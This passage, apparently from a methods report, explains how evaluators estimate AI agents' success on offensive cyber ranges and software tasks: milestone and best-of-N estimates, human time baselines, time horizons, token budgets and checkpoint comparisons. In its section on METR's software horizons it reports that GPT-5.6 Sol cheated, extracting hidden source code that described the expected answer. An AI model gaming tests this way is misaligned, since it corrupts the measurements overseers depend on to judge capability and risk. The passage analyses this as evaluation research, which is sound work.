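For larger numbers of attempts, the bound is roughly 3 divided by that number. Bringing it below 1% would take 299 attempts with no successes.

The test does not rule out a 26% success rate for Opus 4.6, although that is not a best guess. At that rate, an attacker with five independent attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The 26% upper bound applies only to attempts with the same scaffold and token budget.

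The failures must also be genuine attempts. If three of ten failures were refusals, the upper bound on the model's completion rate when it tries would be 35%, calculated from the other seven.

### Estimating success from milestones

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways of estimating success rates that are too low to measure with whole attempts. One, the milestone method, divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. Evaluators start the agent several times at each stage, with the earlier stages already done, and record how often it completes that stage. They multiply these rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task. If an agent completes each of four stages 20% of the time, its estimated chance is 0.2^4, or 1 in 625. Evaluators would need 625 whole attempts on average to see one success, but a few dozen shorter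 runs can give a rough estimate of the four rates.

The method can produce a very low upper bound even when every run fails. On one task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong's team put the chance of completing the whole task at less than 1 in 2,700, using a 97.5% upper bound. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given a bound of about 9%.

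This precision depends on the assumption that the agent can succeed only by passing every milestone in order. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested this assumption in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. They made 100 whole attempts at each task and 100 runs at each milestone, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When they counted a whole attempt as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks.

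The milestone method underestimated the success rate when any attempt that produced the right final answer counted as a success. For seven of the ten tasks, the true rate was above the upper limit of the estimate. In one task, where an agent had to follow clues through a series of folders, the method estimated a success rate of 39%, but the agent reached the right answer in 79% of its full attempts. Cyber ranges could have the same problem if an agent can skip steps or find a route that the designers didn't plan.

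Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks that a model can't complete without help. At each point, the model proposes several possible next actions, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by

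1 ÷ (i × (i + 1))

Picking the first suggestion halves the estimate, and picking the third divides it by 12, on the reasoning that the further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received.

Expert best-of-N can underestimate success because it halves the estimate at each step even when the model needs no help. In Højmark and colleagues' simplest task, an agent had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it, through eight milestones. The agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%. The formula gives this result for eight steps if the expert always accepts the first suggestion, since 0.5^8 is about 0.4%.

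The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, even though the researchers left out failed runs, which should have raised the estimates. The estimates also showed little relation to the true rates. The researchers argued that no correction could fix the method in general, because adding trivial steps to an easy task would eventually give it the same score as a hard task, even though the agent would still nearly always succeed at the easy one.

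Højmark and colleagues presented these results at a 2024 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The models they tested are now old, and none of the tasks was a cyberattack. But the problem with the expert best-of-N formula doesn't depend on the model, and the milestone method will miss alternative routes whenever an agent can find them.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have since applied the milestone method to repeated attempts. They used the record of forty failures by the Gemini models to work out how many tries an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each go at a single milestone as one try. The limit is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. The second limit is lower because an agent that keeps its progress doesn't need its four successes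 to come in a row.

These limits also depend on assumptions that the milestone runs don't test. The agent must have no other route to the goal, and must do no better in states it reaches by itself than in the prepared ones. Its successes at different milestones must not share a cause. Suppose an agent understands a network in 20% of its attempts, and passes every milestone when it does and none otherwise. Each milestone would have a 20% success rate, and multiplying four of them would give 0.16%, but the agent would complete the whole task 20% of the time.

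Each attempt at the cyber range The Last Ones starts from the same foothold, so an agent that fails at step 25 loses all its progress. A real intruder who fails at a step but goes unnoticed might still control the machines he had taken over, and could continue from there. Even pass@k could understate the risk from such an intruder, because it counts only attempts that complete the whole route from the beginning.

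## Comparing results with human working time

The reliability of a claim such as "AI model does 20 hours of expert work" depends on where the human time figure came from and whether the agent finished the whole task or only part of it.

### Where human times come from

The most direct method is to time people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four timed attempts at each of its software tasks. METR keeps the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used a value from an expert.

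Timing experts is expensive, so early evaluators of cyber skills used free records from hacking competitions instead. Cybench labeled each task with its first-solve time, the time at which the first competitor solved it. *BRIDGE* (2026) reports that these times ranged from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours.

A first-solve time can understate or overstate the work a task requires. It belongs to the fastest of many competitors, so it is usually shorter than a typical expert's time. Competitors also often work in teams, so one recorded hour may represent several hours of work. But the recorded time may also include time the team spent on other problems first. After a reader objected that first-solve times are the fastest in a group, Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, agreed that this might be a major reason why his estimates of AI ability were so low.

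Some recorded human times are implausible as working time. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of exercises in attacking AI systems, lists an average human solve time of 2,439.9 hours for one challenge, which is more than 100 days without a break. The clock probably kept running while people slept, went to work or forgot about the problem. Agents solved other challenges in minutes. Dividing the human time by the agent's time would greatly exaggerate the agent's advantage if most of the human time was idle.

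The cheapest method is to ask experts for an estimate, and it is often the only practical one for very long tasks because few professionals can spare several days for a test. Researchers have also tried to infer human times from the performance of AI models. *BRIDGE* does this using METR's timed tasks for calibration, and leaves out Cybench tasks that no model solved. These inferred times can fill gaps, but they are poor evidence of how models compare with people because they are partly based on the models' own results.

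### Whose time counts

A time of "four hours" could describe a leading specialist, a typical professional or a keen student, and some people would never finish. Sperisen and colleagues found that novices and technical users struggled with harder CTF challenges even with eight hours and help from chatbots from August 2025. Most attempts by such a group would produce no completion time.

Evaluators then have to decide how to count failed attempts. Suppose four experts try a task. Two finish, after 2 and 8 hours, and two give up after 10 hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is 4 hours, but the four experts worked a total of 30 hours for two successes, or 15 hours per success. Both numbers are correct, and the second is the human equivalent of the cost per success that Irregular proposed for agents.

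METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that these times tend toward a lower bound on human time. The exclusion also makes comparisons slightly unfair to the AI, because its own failures still lower its success rate.

Human working time also depends on how familiar the person is with the task. METR's times are meant to represent someone who knows the field but has no particular knowledge of the task. This suits a comparison with an agent, which also starts without that knowledge. An administrator of the simulated company's network would need far less time, because he would already know which machines mattered and where the documents were. An expert who had attempted the range before would have a similar advantage.

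Estimates have the same problem, though it is less obvious. The people best placed to estimate the time for a range are often its designers, but they know the route and can easily forget the hours a newcomer would spend on dead ends. Their estimate would then be too short, and it would leave out the tedious searching that Ghanem wanted ranges to test.

### The 20 hours for The Last Ones

AISI does not appear to have published a timed human run that would check its time estimate for The Last Ones. The test could take one expert 10 hours and another 40. Revising the estimate would change every headline about how many hours of expert work a model had done, but not any model's average steps or completions.

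Unlike the total time, a few timed runs by professionals would show how the hours divide among the steps, how often professionals fail, and where they get stuck. If professionals and agents stalled at the same step, evaluators could be more confident that the step was hard rather than broken.

Evaluators can also have people and agents work on the same network and compare their results. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) does this in authorised security testing. It argues that nobody had previously evaluated capable agents comprehensively in a real production environment. A direct comparison needs no conversion into hours, but its result applies only to the people and the network involved.

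### Why 22 steps are not 13.75 hours

The share of steps a model completes equals the share of expert working time only if the completed steps take an expert as long, on average, as the rest. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, which under that assumption would represent 22/32 of 20 hours, or 13.75 hours of expert work.

An invented range shows how wrong it can be. An expert needs 15 minutes for each of 24 steps and 105 minutes for each of the other 8, which makes 6 hours plus 14 hours, or 20 in all. If the short steps come first, an agent that completes 16 steps is halfway along the route but has done only 4 hours of the work. The position of the long steps makes a large difference:

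| Position of the 8 long steps | Human time for first 16 steps | Human time for first 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Every fourth step | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| At the beginning | 16 hours | 17.5 hours |

AISI has not said how the 20 hours divide among the steps of The Last Ones, so it is unclear how much human working time the 22 steps represent.

Even if the evaluator knew how long every step takes a human, converting the average number of steps into hours could be misleading. Suppose the long steps come at the end and an agent's ten attempts resemble Mythos Preview's, with three finishing and the other seven averaging 17.7 steps, all stopping before the long ones. Each finished attempt covers 20 hours of human work and the others average about 4.4, so the overall average is 9.1 hours. Converting the average of 22 steps gives only 5.5 hours. The evaluator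 therefore has to convert each attempt into hours before averaging.

Even then, "it finished a task estimated at 20 hours in 3 of 10 attempts" is a safer summary than "9.1 hours of work", because it includes both the success rate and the human time and leaves out partial attempts.

### Human time, running time and cost

An agent's running time is separate from the human time for its task. Readers could also confuse the different figures reported for AISI's Zero Energy range. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in the title of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to the fastest of 12 successful runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

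Engadget also reports that AISI spent five months building the range. That is how long it took to design and build the network, and an expert attacker might need much more or much less time to break into it. Comparing the five months with "five hours" could therefore give the false impression that the model did five months of human work in an afternoon.

Running time depends partly on factors other than skill. A developer could halve it by serving the same model on faster chips, and a slow network scan could lengthen it. Cost depends on the price list. In the Zero Energy results, cost is roughly proportional to running time, since the median runs of both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour. A price cut would change that relationship without changing what either model can do.

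Comparing an agent's cost with a human expert's requires the expert's hourly rate and working time, and the agent's cost per attempt and success rate. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs 20 hours, for a total of $2,000, while an agent's attempts cost $100 each and 30% succeed. The agent then costs about $333 per success. If some experts would fail, the $2,000 understates the human cost per success, because it covers only a successful job.

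### How a time horizon works

Testing a model on one long range shows whether it can complete that range. To summarise performance across tasks of many lengths, METR developed the time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Estimating it requires a large set of tasks with known human times, which the model attempts repeatedly. The horizon does not measure how long the agent can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

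METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A higher α shifts the curve towards longer tasks, and a higher β makes it fall more steeply. A program finds the values of α and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

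The formula is easiest to follow when β is about 0.69, because each doubling of the human time then halves the odds. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would perform as follows:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

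The 80% horizon in this example is a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing one evaluator's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would therefore introduce a fourfold difference unrelated to the models. Ord concluded from METR's ratio that if horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's first study, models will succeed 80% of the time in about 14 months at tasks they now complete half the time.

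METR also gives similar tasks less weight, because a model that solves one will probably solve the others. A family of nine related tasks counts as much as three unrelated ones.

Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the curve fits METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were not much harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version did, and the gain was mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Difficulty could also level off in a cyber suite, but over a different range of human times.

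They also found that a model's repeated runs at the same task gave the same result far more often than the simple curve implies. All runs succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with a predicted 60%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours tends to solve some four-hour tasks nearly every time and others almost never, rather than having an even chance on each. A model's horizon is therefore not enough to determine its completion rate on a particular 20-hour range.

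The tasks also differ from ordinary work in that they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an average of 3.2, with no task above 8. A model's time horizon could well be shorter on messier jobs.

### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks, using expert estimates of the human times. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 50% horizon that rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and described this as an upper bound, so the horizon may have grown faster.

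The later series uses a stricter standard of 80% success and caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. By May 2026, AISI had timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. In November 2025 it calculated that horizons were doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Over a year, horizons grow almost threefold at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

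The February estimate did not depend on any single model. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. It was also similar to the doubling time for software tasks, which AISI calculated from METR's results at 80% success as 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so much better than either trend predicted that the suite could barely measure them. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Even with the low token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. An evaluator needs tasks on which the model starts to fail to locate an 80% horizon. With almost no failures, the data fit a horizon just beyond the longest task nearly as well as one many times longer, so AISI's charts give these models very high upper limits.

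The six longest tasks also had few timed human runs, so the human times are least certain for the tasks that matter most. The horizons of the strongest models are too long if the experts AISI timed were unusually slow, and too short if those experts were unusually fast.

AISI excludes its ranges from these estimates. In May it had only two ranges, compared with a large set of smaller tasks with human timings. A 20-hour range measures each model's success rate at only one task length, and Nguyen and Fithian's finding about repeated runs suggests that ten attempts at one range provide little information about other tasks of that length. The result might reflect one difficult step on one network, and the 20 hours is itself an estimate. Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts therefore do not establish a 50% horizon of 20 hours, but they are useful evidence that its success on short exercises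 carries over to a longer operation.

AISI has continued to use the short tasks without converting the results into hours. In July 2026, it compared open and closed models on 70 of these tasks, with five attempts per task and the same token cap. It compared them by average success, which can be calculated without knowing how long the tasks take people.

### The effect of the token budget on horizons

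AISI chose a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, knowing that it understated what newer models could do. In its later study, the 80% horizon at the frontier was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, which AISI did not name, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure needs some caution. If the suite's longest task was still 12 hours, as in May, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. AISI had also found in May that it could not calculate horizons without the cap, because the models rarely failed. Its later calculation used a penalised fit, which prevents extreme curves when the data contain few failures. This gives a usable estimate, but its exact size depends partly on the penalty.

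Giving models twenty times as many tokens lengthened the frontier horizon only sevenfold. AISI also found that the tokens needed for a task rise with human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold if tokens were the only limit. Something else, presumably a lack of skill, must have stopped the models on many longer tasks.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because AISI's 4.7-month estimate is based on a period longer than one year.

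A time horizon should therefore be reported with its token budget, as with the step curves for ranges. AISI's example of a full statement is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resembled those in AISI's suite.

### Other estimates for cyber tasks

Independent researchers have estimated cyber time horizons since 2025, and their early results differed widely. In July 2025, Peters combined five public benchmarks whose tasks take humans from half a second to 25 hours. He found that the best models had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and that horizons doubled about every 5 months.

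Two months earlier, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) had put the 50% horizon at about one hour, ten times the later estimate. It used results from Cyber Apocalypse, a Hack The Box competition in which the best AI agent finished in the top 21% of the 3,994 human teams that solved at least one challenge. The hour refers to the effort of a median participant, who is slower than the first team to solve a problem, so part of the gap probably comes from whose time each study used. The two studies also used different tasks and agents.

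In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed the weaknesses of his first study: each model attempted each task only once, he relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions. He explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that a grant for his move into AI safety led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit.

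Lyptus then repeated the work with ten professional security practitioners and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of about three hours with 2 million tokens. Increasing the token budget to 10 million raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which supports AISI's finding that tests with low token budgets miss much of what recent models can do.

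The Lyptus and AISI figures are closer than they look and do not obviously conflict. If the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, Lyptus's three hours at 50% corresponds to roughly 45 minutes at 80%, close to the 40 minutes AISI found for its unnamed recent model at a similar budget. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the tasks differ and the one-quarter ratio comes from software tasks.

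Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index that uses no human times, which provides another check on whether there was an unusual jump in the spring of 2026. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Errors in human timing cannot explain those gaps, so the jump in AISI's horizons is more likely to have been real, even though AISI's suite could not measure its size.

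### METR's software horizons and cheating

METR's software horizons have the longest record, but the estimates become less certain as models approach the longest tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

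| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper bound of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work and far longer than any task in the suite.

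An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different horizons. A model makes ten runs at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If doubling the human time halves the odds of success, as in the earlier table, those rates correspond to horizons of about 7, 16 and 37 hours. The real spread was wider, partly because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

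METR usually counts cheating as failure. This prevents a model from gaining credit for finding the answer by cheating, but it may understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Discarding the attempts makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, because it removes likely failures. It would be neutral if cheating were equally common on easy and hard tasks. Counting the attempts as successes measures how often the model can satisfy the grading program by any means.

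Under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Either of the other rules would change that ranking. METR instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, along with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

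## Comparing models and model versions

GPT-5.6 Sol's place in METR's ranking depended on how METR treated cheating. A model's rank on a cyber range can also depend on the evaluator's choices, such as how many tokens each model may use and where in the network it starts. Evaluators can attribute a difference in scores to the models only if they keep these choices the same for every model.

### What to keep the same

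An evaluator who wants to compare two models on a range should fix:

- the version of the range, including any repairs
- the agent's access at the start
- the scaffold
- the token budget and any other limits on an attempt
- whether the model's safeguards are on or off
- the number of attempts

If one of these changes, the older models need new runs before their scores go on the same chart as the newer models' scores. If only the number of attempts changes, adding attempts to the smaller set is enough.

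Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave models more starting access on Zero Energy than AISI intended. AISI will correct this in the next version, so its scores will not be comparable with the current ones.

Evaluators disagree about what a fair scaffold is. AISI uses one simple scaffold for its time horizons. This makes the models easier to compare, but the scaffold may suit some better than others. METR tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and then chooses a scaffold for it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This gives a better idea of what each model can do, but the score also depends on how well METR chose the scaffold.

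AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that a restricted token budget, even when it is the same for every model, can make comparisons unequal because it hides more of what newer models can do.

Evaluators also need to record the exact checkpoint, because one product name can cover several. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) identifies Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" and gives the month he used it. METR lists one of its results under "Claude Mythos Preview (early)".

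Rerunning older models is expensive, and sometimes impossible because the developer has withdrawn them. Evaluators who expect to change a range should run a few models on both versions of the range while those models are still available. Alternating attempts by the old and new models also helps, because a temporary fault in the range is then more likely to affect both.

### Two checkpoints with one name

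After its April tests, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the older checkpoint and GPT-5.5 each finished it in 3 of 10. AISI noted that a later version of the same model can change AISI's estimates as much as a new release can. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported the new result under the name "Claude Mythos Preview" without mentioning the change of checkpoint. Readers who remembered the April result could have thought that one model had scored both 3 and 6 out of 10.

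The number of completions doubled, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true completion rate. An exact 95% interval shows which rates are compatible with a result. For 3 completions in 10, the lower limit is the rate at which a model would finish three or more of ten attempts only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

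| Model and range | Completions | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Older Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Fisher's exact test compares the two checkpoints directly. If they are equally good, chance alone decided which 9 of the 20 attempts finished. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 attempts from 20. The newer checkpoint has six or more of the completions in 31,060 of them, or 18.5%, and the older checkpoint has six or more in another 18.5%. A gap at least as large as the observed one would therefore occur by chance 37% of the time, so the p-value is 0.37.

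This is weak evidence of a change by the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05, but it isn't evidence that nothing changed. If the true completion rate had doubled from 30% to 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per checkpoint would detect the improvement, with a p-value below 0.05, only about 12% of the time. Because the older checkpoint completed 3 of its 10 attempts, the newer one would have needed to complete at least 9 of 10 for a p-value below 0.05. To detect a change of this size 80% of the time, an evaluator would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint.

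The p-value is also not the probability that the checkpoints are equally good. To estimate the probability that the newer one is better, an analyst has to say what he believed before the test. If he considered every completion rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for each checkpoint, these results would give a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher rate. An interval for the size of the change is more informative than either number. One common approximation gives an interval from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60.

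The same uncertainty applies when two models have equal scores. GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos Preview each finished three attempts, but their true completion rates could differ by up to 36 percentage points in either direction.

### What Cooling Tower and step counts add

AISI had results from Cooling Tower as well as The Last Ones. The older checkpoint had never finished Cooling Tower, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. Those completions are enough to show, without a statistical test, that the newer checkpoint can finish that range, at least under AISI's conditions. To do so, it must have got past the ordinary office systems where the older one stalled.

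It is still uncertain whether the newer checkpoint is more capable than its predecessor on Cooling Tower. AISI did not state in its April report how many attempts the older checkpoint made. If it made ten, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for that range alone. Combining the two ranges gives stronger evidence. Across both, the newer checkpoint finished 9 attempts and the older one finished 3. If the checkpoints were equally good on each range, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

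This calculation assumes that only the checkpoint changed between April and May. If AISI had also improved the scaffold, for example, the completions could not show how much of the gain came from the model.

Step counts can add still more. AISI's May chart plots average steps, but the accompanying text gives only the completions. An invented example shows how much the missing numbers could matter. Suppose the older checkpoint's unfinished attempts stopped after 8, 10, 14, 18, 21, 25 and 28 steps, which fits its average of 22. The newer checkpoint finished six attempts, and its other four could have gone well or badly:

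| Newer checkpoint's unfinished attempts | Average steps | Gain in steps | Rough 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 24, 26 and 28 steps | 29.0 | 7.0 | 0 to 14 |
| 8, 10, 14 and 18 steps | 24.2 | 2.2 | −7 to 11 |

The completions are the same in both rows. In the top row, the newer checkpoint also got further when it failed, so the evidence of improvement is much stronger than from completions alone. In the bottom row, the newer checkpoint finished more often, but its failed attempts stopped as early as its predecessor's weaker ones, so the average does little to show whether it improved. These intervals are rough because they use a method meant for larger samples.

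### Attempts that drop out of an average

AISI's April chart for The Last Ones puts nine models together, but they did not all have the same number of attempts or the same budget. AISI gives the details in the caption:

| Models | Attempts up to 10 million tokens | Attempts up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 5 |
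| Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 | None |

The chart shows results for all nine models at 10 million tokens, with at least ten attempts each. At 100 million, it shows three models with ten attempts each and four with five. It has no results beyond 10 million for the two oldest models. More tokens would probably have helped them little, given what AISI and Irregular found about older models, but the chart can't be used to confirm this.

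A model's line can shift when the number of attempts drops from 15 to 5, and the size of the shift depends on which attempts continue. Suppose that at 10 million tokens, ten attempts have completed 6 steps each and five have completed 9 each, for an average of 7. The line jumps to 9 if only the five better attempts continue, or drops to 6 if five of the weaker ones do. Choosing the five at random avoids a systematic error, but the line would still typically move by about half a step.

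A drop is easy to recognise as an artefact because an attempt can't lose steps it has already completed, but a jump looks just like progress. To avoid both, evaluators can plot the five long attempts as a separate line from the start and compare the larger group only up to 10 million tokens.

By July, AISI was using the same number of attempts for each average. In its comparison of open and closed models, each average on The Last Ones came from ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens.

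### When the yardstick changes

METR (2026) made a larger change to a test that it had already used on many models. In January, it released Time Horizon 1.1, which changed both the tasks and the software used to run them. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those.

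METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out models that were no longer available, needed major changes to their scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. Many models therefore have only an old score, and comparing it with another model's new score can be misleading:

| Model | Old 50% horizon | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
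| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| OpenAI's o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 114 minutes | Not re-estimated |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had a longer horizon than o3. Comparing the most recent number for each model would put o3 ahead, 121 minutes to 114, although no single set of tasks had produced that order. The later of the two GPT-4 versions appeared to be over 50% better than the earlier one on the old tasks, but the two are almost level on the new ones.

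The new tasks also made progress look faster, because they lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so measure a slightly different trend.

METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software to find out how much the new software mattered. GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often with the old software, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new. On the new tasks, three models scored about the same with both versions of the software. By changing the software and the tasks separately, METR could conclude that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates.

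In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that had made the curves in METR (2026) slightly too shallow. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Anyone who compared a recent model's uncorrected horizon with a later model's corrected one would therefore have underestimated the progress between them.

METR kept the result of every attempt, so it could repeat the analysis for all the models without running any of them again. Evaluators who keep only each model's average steps could not do this.

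METR's tests of other curves suggest that even the corrected numbers can change unexpectedly. METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks to fit, the curve became much steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

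The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the horizons of most models changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's estimate. It regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its estimates, and that uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

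### Open models and Kimi K3

Evaluators often compare models by how many months one trails another. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from January to September 2025.

The two ends of AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 come from different tests. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short tasks, but matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, by average steps on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

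AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities near those of Opus 4.6, which supports the shorter lag. But short tasks and ranges can give different estimates of the lag, and a single number of months would hide the difference.

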